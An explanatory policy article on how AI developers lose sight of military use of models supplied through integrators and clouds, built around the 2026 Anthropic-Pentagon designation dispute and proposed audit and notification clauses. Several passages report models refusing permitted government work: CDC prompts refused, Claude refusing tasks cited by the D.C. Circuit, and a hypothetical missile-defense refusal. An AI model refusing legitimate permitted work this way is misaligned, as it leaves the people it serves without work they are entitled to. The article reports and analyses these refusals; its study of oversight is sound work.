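# How AI developers could oversee military use of models supplied through intermediaries

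## How developers lose sight of military use

Armed forces increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, for work ranging from preparing slides to analyzing intelligence. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, often supplies it to the military through intermediaries. An intermediary may be an integrator such as Palantir, which builds the model into software for a military customer; a cloud platform such as Amazon's, which supplies the computers the model runs on; or a reseller. Developers set conditions on what customers may do with their models, but a developer that sells through intermediaries may have no way to learn the end use, the task for which the military uses the model.

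The problem became a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to drop its limits against the US Department of Defense using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain procurements on national security grounds. A federal court in California found the designation unlawful in August 2026, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The litigation also produced rare sworn evidence about what a developer can see after it hands over a model for classified work.

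### Who promises what to whom

A developer usually sets its limits in a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. In a military supply chain, the party that accepts this policy may be an intermediary. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, gives the clearest account of this. The Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always barred the two uses that later caused the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified the designation, also placed Anthropic's terms in a contract with "our Prime contractor", the company that deals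 directly with the government.

A limit on use binds everyone in such a chain only if each contract requires the next one to include it. A clause that requires this is called a flow-down clause. If a later contract omits the limit, the developer has a promise from the integrator but none from the people who use the model.

Developers also deal with the Pentagon directly. In July 2025 it signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements. These fall outside the ordinary federal procurement rules, and their remedies are mostly the ones the parties negotiate, so a developer probably has no right to inspect records unless it negotiated one.

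In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, whatever the vendor's usage policy says. Anthropic publicly refused to accept these terms in February. A developer that accepts them gives up its own limits and can check only whether a use was legal, which is hard to judge from outside a classified operation.

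### From a military command to the model and back

An analyst at a military command can use Claude by asking a question in Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Officials used Claude this way while monitoring the seizure of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in January 2026, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026).

The analyst may never write to the model directly, because software of this kind can compose the prompt itself, adding documents and instructions to whatever the analyst typed or clicked. Language models also make up only about 10 to 20 percent of a typical customized application, according to Albergotti, who had spoken to people at Palantir. The integrator's layer could therefore hold the fullest record, including the user, the command, the data behind the question and what the software did with the answer.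 It is not publicly clear whether Palantir keeps such logs for classified customers, the customers keep them, or both do.

The software passes the prompt to the cloud, which for Claude meant Amazon's Top Secret Cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that when a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a deep copy of the developer's software in an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or outputs. AWS does let account holders turn on logging of the inputs and outputs of the models they use, and on a military system the account holder would presumably be the integrator or the government. This is how Bedrock works in general, and Amazon may run its classified regions differently in some details, but the court evidence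 about Claude supports the same conclusion.

The output then returns to the analyst through the cloud and the integrator's software. On this route, neither the question nor the answer passes through a computer that the developer controls.

### A commercial service and a classified copy

When a business buys Claude directly from Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic runs the model and receives the traffic. For its most capable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for keeping prompts and outputs. Anthropic keeps them because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, a reason that also matters for military use. Automated systems assess what Anthropic keeps, and real-time classifiers (small programs that judge whether a request looks harmful) cover all traffic. When its classifiers flag a chat as a breach, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years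 and the classification scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users. The Pentagon got access to it through partner platforms starting in March 2025. The table uses Judge Lin's findings to compare Claude Gov with the commercial service.

| | Anthropic's commercial service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
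|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic receives and stores them | Anthropic could not view them |
| Risk scores | Anthropic holds them and acts on them | A monitor recorded them, but Anthropic could not read them |
| Intervention | Classifiers can step in during use | The monitor could not intervene or affect the model |
| The running model | Anthropic operates it | Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down |
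| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it technically | The limits were purely contractual |

Software running alongside the model was already scoring prompts for risk, which provided a basic means of oversight on the classified side. The developer had no access to those scores, even though it would have known best how to interpret them.

Anthropic also could not learn much about military use from maintaining its models. A deployed Claude model is static, and changing it means training a new model and replacing the old one. Before each replacement, the cloud providers and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations, while Anthropic only responded to feedback and requests. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance, the government approval a company needs to handle classified information. The clearance made it eligible to support classified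 projects but did not let it see the prompts.

Secrecy explains only part of this, because what developers can see also depends on commercial terms, which can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 came to Amazon's ordinary cloud in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, the model's developer. By November AWS had replaced that rule, with no secrecy law involved. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but it shares none of them with Anthropic.

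### How far to trust the accounts

Much of the technical detail in the order comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an obvious motive to describe itself as powerless, since the Pentagon's case began from the fear that it might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the government, which had a motive to show otherwise and full access to its own systems, offered no rebuttal, so the findings are about as well supported as public evidence on a classified deployment is likely to be. Anthropic had also told the appeals court in April that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

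Yet in February, while the two sides were still negotiating, some sources had given a more favorable account. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), one source said the company was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in all cases. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), one source said Anthropic had visibility into military use, but another doubted that the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use.

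These anonymous remarks weigh less than unrebutted sworn evidence, though the two may not flatly contradict each other. Judge Lin found that Anthropic lacked "direct visibility", but a company without it can still hear about uses indirectly. Palantir held regular check-ins with Anthropic. A senior defense official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official discussed the Maduro raid at one of them, and that a Palantir executive took this as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called the account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Under either account, the check-ins gave Anthropic little way to learn about military use. If the defense official is right, a developer that asks about a use risks its relationship with the customer, and if Anthropic is right, the check-ins did not cover end use.

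A US strike in Iran showed why it matters when a developer doesn't know how a military used its model. The strike, on February 28, 2026, hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He still maintained that nobody had crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. His reasoning is coherent, since a ban on autonomous killing does not cover a strike that a person ordered. But it depends on who made the decision inside a military command, and Anthropic would have had no way to verify that from its own systems.

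It is unclear how far the Claude Gov findings apply to other developers. The Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems. The government fully redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks, and The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it had received.

### Visibility, verification and veto

"Oversight" covers several different powers, and much of the argument between developers and the Pentagon comes from running them together.

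Visibility is a developer's ability to learn how its model is used. It matters for engineering because developers do not fully understand how their models will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare partly on these grounds, with Amodei arguing to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. A developer that never hears about failures in the field cannot fix them in the next model. Visibility also matters for accountability because employees, customers and the public will ask a company what its product did, as Bloomberg asked Amodei.

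Verification means establishing that a use complied with the terms. Without it, a developer has only the customer's word that a limit on surveillance was followed. One source told Axios that "the whole game" was building safe infrastructure and having oversight afterwards of how the military used it. Verification would expose real breaches, but it could also help the military, which could use a credible record of compliance to rebut false accusations. Verification requires more than visibility. A prompt that asks a model to match names to addresses might be part of a lawful foreign intelligence task or of mass surveillance of Americans, and the text alone may not show which. The checker also needs to know whose names they are, what authority the unit has to hold them and what it did with the result.

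An operational veto is the power to block or delay a particular military use. The argument for it is that it could prevent irreversible harms, such as unlawful killings, that an audit would only find afterwards. The arguments against it are that the military fears losing a tool in the middle of an operation, and that elected governments, not companies, should direct armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

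A developer can have one of these powers without the others. If it reads logs a month late, it has visibility but no veto. It can also train a model before delivery to refuse certain requests, which blocks uses it will never hear about. The appeals court that sided with the Pentagon in September relied on this ability to build in restrictions. A developer could therefore give up the veto and keep the other powers, though some in the government would resist even that. At a hearing in July 2026, the government's lawyer argued that no company executive had any business questioning how or why the military uses its technology, according to Parloff's live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

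### Five remedies and a hypothetical case

Five remedies aim mainly at visibility and verification:

- Audit and notification rights would let the developer, or a third party, inspect an intermediary's records, and would oblige the intermediary to report specified events such as a new end user or a suspected breach.
- A know-your-customer duty would make the integrator establish which military bodies use the model and what they intend to do with it, and keep that information current.
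- An end-use certificate would be a signed statement by the military recipient of who will use the model, for what, and under which limits on transfer.
- Cleared developer staff would work inside classified programs, where they could see uses that the company's other employees may not.
- Aggregate public reporting would disclose totals, such as the number of uses by category or of suspected breaches, without describing any operation.

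A made-up case helps to compare them. One developer supplies a model to one integrator, which builds it into software for three military commands. The model runs on a classified network, and the developer has a usage policy with the integrator but no contract with the commands. Together the commands send one million prompts a month, ten of which break the terms. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and nobody outside the classified systems knows the real ones.

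In this case, the developer currently sees none of the million prompts. If it could read 1,000 of them, picked at random each month, it would have about a 1 percent chance of drawing at least one of the ten breaches. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to read roughly 259,000 prompts, more than a quarter of the total. It would also have to recognize the breach.

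## Why governments resist vendor oversight

A developer can read prompts from a classified network only with the military's permission, and the Pentagon has objected to far less intrusive oversight. In March 2026, it listed a single question about how its forces had used Claude among its reasons for calling Anthropic a national security threat. Governments have four main objections to vendor oversight: a vendor could obstruct an operation, expose secrets by asking questions, or withdraw a tool that forces depend on, and it has no mandate to decide how a country uses force. Most of these objections apply much more strongly to letting a vendor veto operations than to disclosure, which only informs the vendor of a use.

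### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy as a memorandum on January 9, 2026. Its instruction on "any lawful use" language appears in a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth explained the reasoning that month in a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas, which *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes. He said the Pentagon would not employ models that "won't allow you to fight wars" and would judge models on whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of ideological constraints on lawful military uses.

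Hegseth objected to limits on use. "Any lawful use" language covers what the military may do with a model, but not what the developer may find out afterwards, so a contract could include both the Pentagon's clause and a duty to report. The clause does make it harder for developers to ask for disclosure, because the Pentagon can answer that only legality is left to check and that government lawyers will check it.

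### Obstructing an operation

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

A stronger version of this worry is that the refusals developers train into their models could come at a critical moment, without anyone interfering with the running system. Suppose a missile-defense system relies on a model to sort incoming tracks, and the model declines because the request resembles autonomous killing. The interceptors would not launch, even though nobody at the developer had acted in bad faith or even knew what had happened. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s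 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Refusals have already hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 and had some of its prompts refused until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

The simplest objection is that a vendor could interfere with a model while the military is using it. After Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it could not do this, the government told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not its "true concern". Refusals trained into a model are a more serious problem, but the military can test for them. Before it approved a new Claude model, the Pentagon tested it on prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with those of humans and earlier baselines.

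No test covers every situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at a hearing in May, Katsas said the government would still have an "unpredictable" model, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were right, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, so unpredictability is a reason for caution about every developer. It may even be a reason for some disclosure to developers, since a developer that hears about a wrongful refusal can correct it.

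A developer that reads a record weeks after an operation cannot obstruct it, but might dislike how its model was used and train the next one to refuse such uses. Katsas stressed that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that ability is probably the best argument for treating disclosure as a step towards a veto. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it can protect itself by keeping the old one, though at the current pace of AI progress an old model soon becomes a handicap.

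### Exposing secrets

Prompts on a classified network may name targets, informants and planned operations. The number of prompts alone can also reveal sensitive information. If a command that usually sends 1,000 prompts a day about one country suddenly sends 20,000, anyone who sees the count may guess that something is about to happen. An integrator that answers a developer's question about a particular raid reveals something about it to an outsider, and a pointed refusal to answer may do the same.

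Governments object mainly to disclosure. Reporting to the developer requires sending information out of the classified network, whereas a limit trained into the model before delivery does not. A case-by-case veto by the developer would be worse still, because its staff would have to know about an operation before it took place.

But governments do share secrets with companies. Amazon's cloud and Palantir's software already carry the prompts, and Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance. The parties would have to settle who sees which records, in how much detail and after how long a delay. A cleared reviewer who reads a sample after a three-month delay poses a much smaller risk than a company executive with a live feed.

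Secrecy also seems to have mattered little in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. When Michael summarized why the company had become a threat, he did not accuse it of leaking or seeking classified information. Judge Lin noted that the government had filed its entire record on the public docket. Secrecy still seriously constrains any workable system, but it does not explain why the Pentagon reacted so strongly to a question.

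### Withdrawing a tool in combat

Once a command has trained its analysts on a model and built software around it, it cannot replace the model quickly. President Trump accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk, yet gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. A supplier that chose to withdraw during a war could therefore do real damage. Hegseth said that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

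The D.C. Circuit gave this concern a lot of weight in April, when it refused to suspend one of the designations while the case continued. It compared the financial harm to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

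A contract can address much of this by providing for a long transition. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a copy of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off would keep working in the meantime. Governments also have powers that ordinary customers lack. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #158* that contract language would not stop the government if the country really needed a forbidden use. If so, military officials have less reason to fear a vendor's restrictions, but the contract also gives the developer less protection.

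The objection that a developer could switch off a model applies to disclosure only if a bad finding lets the developer withdraw, since reading records does not itself interrupt service. The two sides could address this by agreeing that a suspected breach leads first to an explanation and a correction, and at worst to the end of the contract after a fixed period. The drawback is that the developer might have to keep supplying the model for a use it believed was wrong.

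### Who decides how a country uses force

One objection to vendor oversight is that voters can remove a president, and courts and legislatures can restrain one, but nobody elects an AI company's board. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a limit they all adopted would work rather like a law that no legislature had passed. Companies could also set bad limits. A company that can forbid mass surveillance today could forbid helping an unpopular ally tomorrow, perhaps to please its investors. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the objection for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that the vendor of a critical system should reserve control over lawful military uses.

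One answer is that refusing to help with a particular use is different from commanding an army. As thezvi pointed out, nobody in the dispute denied that the Pentagon was in charge, and the Pentagon remained free to do what Anthropic would not help with. This argument works well while there are other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many. It would work less well if every leading developer refused the same uses.

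Anthropic's other answer, which Amodei gave to the Pentagon, was that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways existing law was not written to address". Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. Someone could agree with Amodei that the law has a gap and still think that Congress, rather than a vendor, should fill it.

The democratic objection to disclosure is weak, because legislators and inspectors general cannot oversee uses they never hear about, and a developer's findings could help them. However, a company that knows how a war is being fought, and can choose which facts to publish, gains political leverage over the government it supplies. This is a reason to send sensitive findings to public bodies before anyone else, but it does not justify keeping the developer uninformed, since an engineer can ask whether a model failed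 without directing the use of force. In July, the government's lawyer came close to arguing that the developer should know nothing.

### From a question to a designation

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two red lines.

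After the raid on Maduro in January, a defense official claimed that someone from Anthropic had raised the operation with Palantir. Anthropic denied this.

Michael gave a vaguer account in a sworn declaration of March 17, which described a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Judge Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral, about Claude's ability to do the job, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use. Nobody disputed that, before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to the use.

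Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin thought that the second threat undermined the first, since it treated Claude as essential to national security. The two threats are not strictly inconsistent, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software is unlikely to reduce the risk of sabotage.

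Amodei publicly refused on February 26, adding that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis.

The written reasons came afterwards. Michael's memorandum, four pages long, is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In his account, a manageable negotiation turned into an unacceptable threat in four steps:

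1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires.
2. It claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
3. It used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leadership "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems".

Michael wrote that Anthropic's existing terms "clearly permitted" the use in question. By his own account, then, the company had asked about a permitted use, and he held the question against it. This matters for disclosure because a developer that cannot see prompts has few ways besides asking to find out whether a use was permitted.

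The evidence for the "approval role" came from one meeting. In a declaration of March 24, Michael said that on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. If Michael's recollection is right, both sides had a point. Anthropic was offering to relax a flat ban, which would have given the Pentagon more freedom than the ban alone. But an officer who must call a company before using a weapon in a certain way is subject to an operational veto, even if the company is willing to say yes. The parties could have avoided the need for a call by agreeing on the exceptions in advance, or by letting the military act first and report later.

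On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove the company's products within 180 days. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying "we are very close here". Judge Lin found this email hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum of two days earlier.

### Two courts, two statutes

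Anthropic challenged the designations separately because different courts review them. One rests on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how much depended on their wording.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
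|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
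| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not a company openly stating its limits in a negotiation. She also thought the official reasons were a pretext. The limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for classified work, and talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the argument became public. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

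The D.C. Circuit's majority, Katsas and Rao, started from the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, because the word appears in the statute next to "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas answered that people can manipulate a product without bad intent and that the law applies to what a supplier does to the product, whatever its reasons. He called it a "certainty" that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

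As evidence, the majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

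Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing she had seen no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she wrote that Congress had passed FASCSA to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

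The majority has a fair point about the text, since "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". But Henderson's concern about the consequences of that reading is serious. All major developers train their models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the statute could cover almost any of them, and the secretary would largely decide whom to exclude.

The different wording explains why the courts could disagree about what a supply-chain risk is. It does less to explain why they disagreed about free speech, since they drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events. That may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and covered far more than Pentagon purchasing, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

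### What the rulings mean for a vendor that asks

Lin wrote that a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions" or holds out for particular terms. Under her ruling, the Pentagon cannot use section 3252 against a developer merely because it asked an integrator what its model did in a raid. But her free-speech holding concerned public statements on a matter of public concern, so it less clearly covers a private question to a business partner. The ruling also does not oblige the Pentagon to renew the contract of a vendor whose questions annoy it.

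The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about supply-chain risk depends on trained restrictions and a refused contract term. It would not cover a developer that accepted "any lawful use", trained in no limits on military work and asked only for a record of what had happened. Asking for a record does not manipulate anything, and the court did not hold that asking is a supply-chain risk.

Most developers train their models to refuse some requests. If one of them asks about a particular operation, officials might cite the question as evidence that a refusal is likely. The majority treated the disagreement over the overseas operation as one reason for the Pentagon to doubt that Claude would work when needed, although Michael had called the use clearly permitted and Amodei had raised no objection.

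How a developer asks about military use may therefore matter as much as what it asks. Officials can easily take a remark at a check-in just after a raid as an objection, but they are unlikely to see disapproval in a report that the contract requires every quarter, in the same form whatever has happened. This gives developers a practical reason to negotiate disclosure terms before deployment.

The ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology in their work. This makes a developer at odds with the Pentagon a burdensome partner for an integrator, and gives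 the integrator a reason to discourage awkward questions.

The law could still change. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in mid-November, and the exclusion stands until the court acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

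### Israel's Nimbus contract

Israel used contract terms to guard against vendors withdrawing their services. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract worth about $1.2 billion that serves government bodies, including the military. According to leaked documents reported in October 2025 by the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they conclude that its use breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials reportedly worried that employees, shareholders or campaigners might push the companies to cut Israel off over its treatment of Palestinians.

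The reported Nimbus terms go further than "any lawful use" language because they also prevent the vendor from suspending service, the usual response when a customer violates the usage policy.

The leaked terms also reportedly require Google and Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to say so. The company would signal the order by paying Israel a sum that corresponds to the foreign country's telephone code. The reported terms give the companies no equivalent right to learn what Israel does with their technology. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

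In September 2025, Microsoft, which was not part of Nimbus, took the kind of action Israel had been guarding against. It disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's data. Those records gave it enough information to act, but it needed the Guardian's reporting to know where to look.

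## Writing audit and notification rights into contracts

A developer that cannot see how a military uses its model can ask for a contract that requires someone to tell it. Notification rights cover only what the other party notices and is willing to report. A right to audit that party's records can also uncover breaches that went unnoticed or were hidden.

Nobody appears to have published a complete audit and notification clause for military AI, but the parts are familiar from software licensing and federal contracting. Drafting such a clause is easier than getting the right party to sign it.

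### Which contract can carry the right

A federal agency that buys AI as an ordinary commercial product starts from the vendor's terms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained the rules in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, an agency can ask for broader rights than other customers get, but the vendor has to agree and may want more money. A developer that sells directly could therefore put an audit right in its standard terms. If the agency adds AI to an existing software license, or orders from a catalog whose terms another agency negotiated, it usually inherits the existing terms, and adding an audit right would mean renegotiating them.

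Federal buyers already accept some audits by vendors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has standard text for commercial purchases. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) contains the current version, which allows for supplier terms that let the supplier audit a government user's compliance. The supplier pays for the audit, and any discrepancy it finds may lead to a charge, which the agency can dispute. The text seems meant for checking license fees, such as when an agency has paid for 500 users but has 700. An audit of whether analysts used a model for mass surveillance would be far more intrusive. Still, the text is hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors may never inspect how the government uses their products.

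Other transaction agreements have no such default text. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that they also fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a route for claims against the government. The parties may write in a similar procedure but don't have to. A developer would have to negotiate both the audit right and what happens if the Pentagon refuses to honor it. It could in theory get very good terms this way, but the Pentagon brings its "any lawful use" policy to the negotiations, and Tillipman thinks the designation of Anthropic gives other companies strong reasons to accept whatever the government demands.

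Developers can probably secure audit and notification rights most easily in their private contracts with integrators, because the Pentagon does not have to sign these contracts, the parties can mostly set their own terms, and the integrator wants the model. Unfortunately, these contracts also have the most limited reach.

Tillipman doubts that any of these contracts can do what people now expect of them. She describes the current American approach as "regulation by contract", in which the rules for military AI come from deals between the government and individual vendors instead of from statutes. These deals bind only their signatories, who can rewrite them without public debate. In her view, enforcement depends less on a contract's wording than on the technical controls the vendor keeps after deployment, and contractual remedies usually arrive months or years after the disputed use. She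 wants Congress and the courts to settle the underlying questions.

An audit right would inform a company and not the public, so it would not meet her main objection. But it would help with enforcement, since a developer with neither technical control nor information cannot enforce anything. The government also has its own interest in better records. Tillipman argues that agencies buying quickly on commercial terms often fail to secure adequate audit rights for themselves.

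### Why a right against the integrator may stop there

In a hypothetical case, a developer supplies a model to three military commands through an integrator, and its contract lets it inspect the integrator's usage records. The developer asks for the records for March. The integrator refuses because the commands control the records, which are on a classified network. The developer can accuse the integrator of breaking the contract and perhaps claim damages, but it still cannot see the records and has no claim against the commands.

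The developer could address this with a flow-down clause, which would bar the integrator from supplying a military command until the command accepted the reporting duty in its own contract. But terms in federal contracting normally flow from the government down to its suppliers, and the developer is near the bottom of that chain. Its reporting term would have to move up the chain to the customer with the most bargaining power.

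An end-user license is one way to extend audit and notification rights to a government customer that bought through an intermediary. GSA's standard text treats a supplier's commercial agreement as binding on the agency that places the order, so a developer's terms can in principle reach that agency. The same text deletes or rewrites terms that conflict with federal law, including any that would let the supplier suspend service unilaterally.

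If the Pentagon accepts the term, the developer has a promise that covers the commands as well as the integrator. If it refuses, the developer at least learns before delivery that it won't be able to see how the model is used. But a flow-down clause cannot authorize anyone to release classified information. The developer may also be unable to enforce the promise itself, because the commands made it to the integrator, which would then have to enforce it against its own best customer. The developer, the integrator and the military customer could solve this enforcement problem by signing a short agreement that covers only reporting, while the main contracts continue to govern price and performance.

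### What the clause needs

Notices should be triggered only by events the integrator learns about in its ordinary work, such as a new command or network, a change to the model's safety settings, a loss of usage logs or a suspected breach of the usage policy. "Use in a combat operation" would be a bad trigger because the notice itself would reveal the operation.

How well a notification clause works depends a lot on how much the integrator must know before it has to report. If the duty begins only with "actual knowledge" of a breach, the integrator can avoid it by not looking for breaches. A "reason to suspect" standard is harder to avoid, but it will produce more false alarms, each of which may annoy the customer.

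Notification deadlines can be looser than in cybersecurity, where 72 hours is common. A developer that cannot change the running model will mostly use what it learns to improve the next one or to raise a concern, so it can accept a few weeks' delay in exchange for more detail. Notice that a new military command will use the model is an exception, because it is most useful before access begins, while the parties can still agree on terms.

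The audit clause should list the records the developer can inspect, because the parties could dispute whether any given record is covered by a phrase like "all relevant records". The list should include which units have access, which model version and safety settings they use, how many requests they send, any risk scores, and the prompts and outputs behind a suspected breach. The clause should also require the integrator to keep these records, since the developer can't inspect logs that the integrator has deleted.

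The developer's engineers would understand these records best, but a military customer is more likely to admit an independent auditor with a security clearance or one of the government's own inspectors. The clause could name either.

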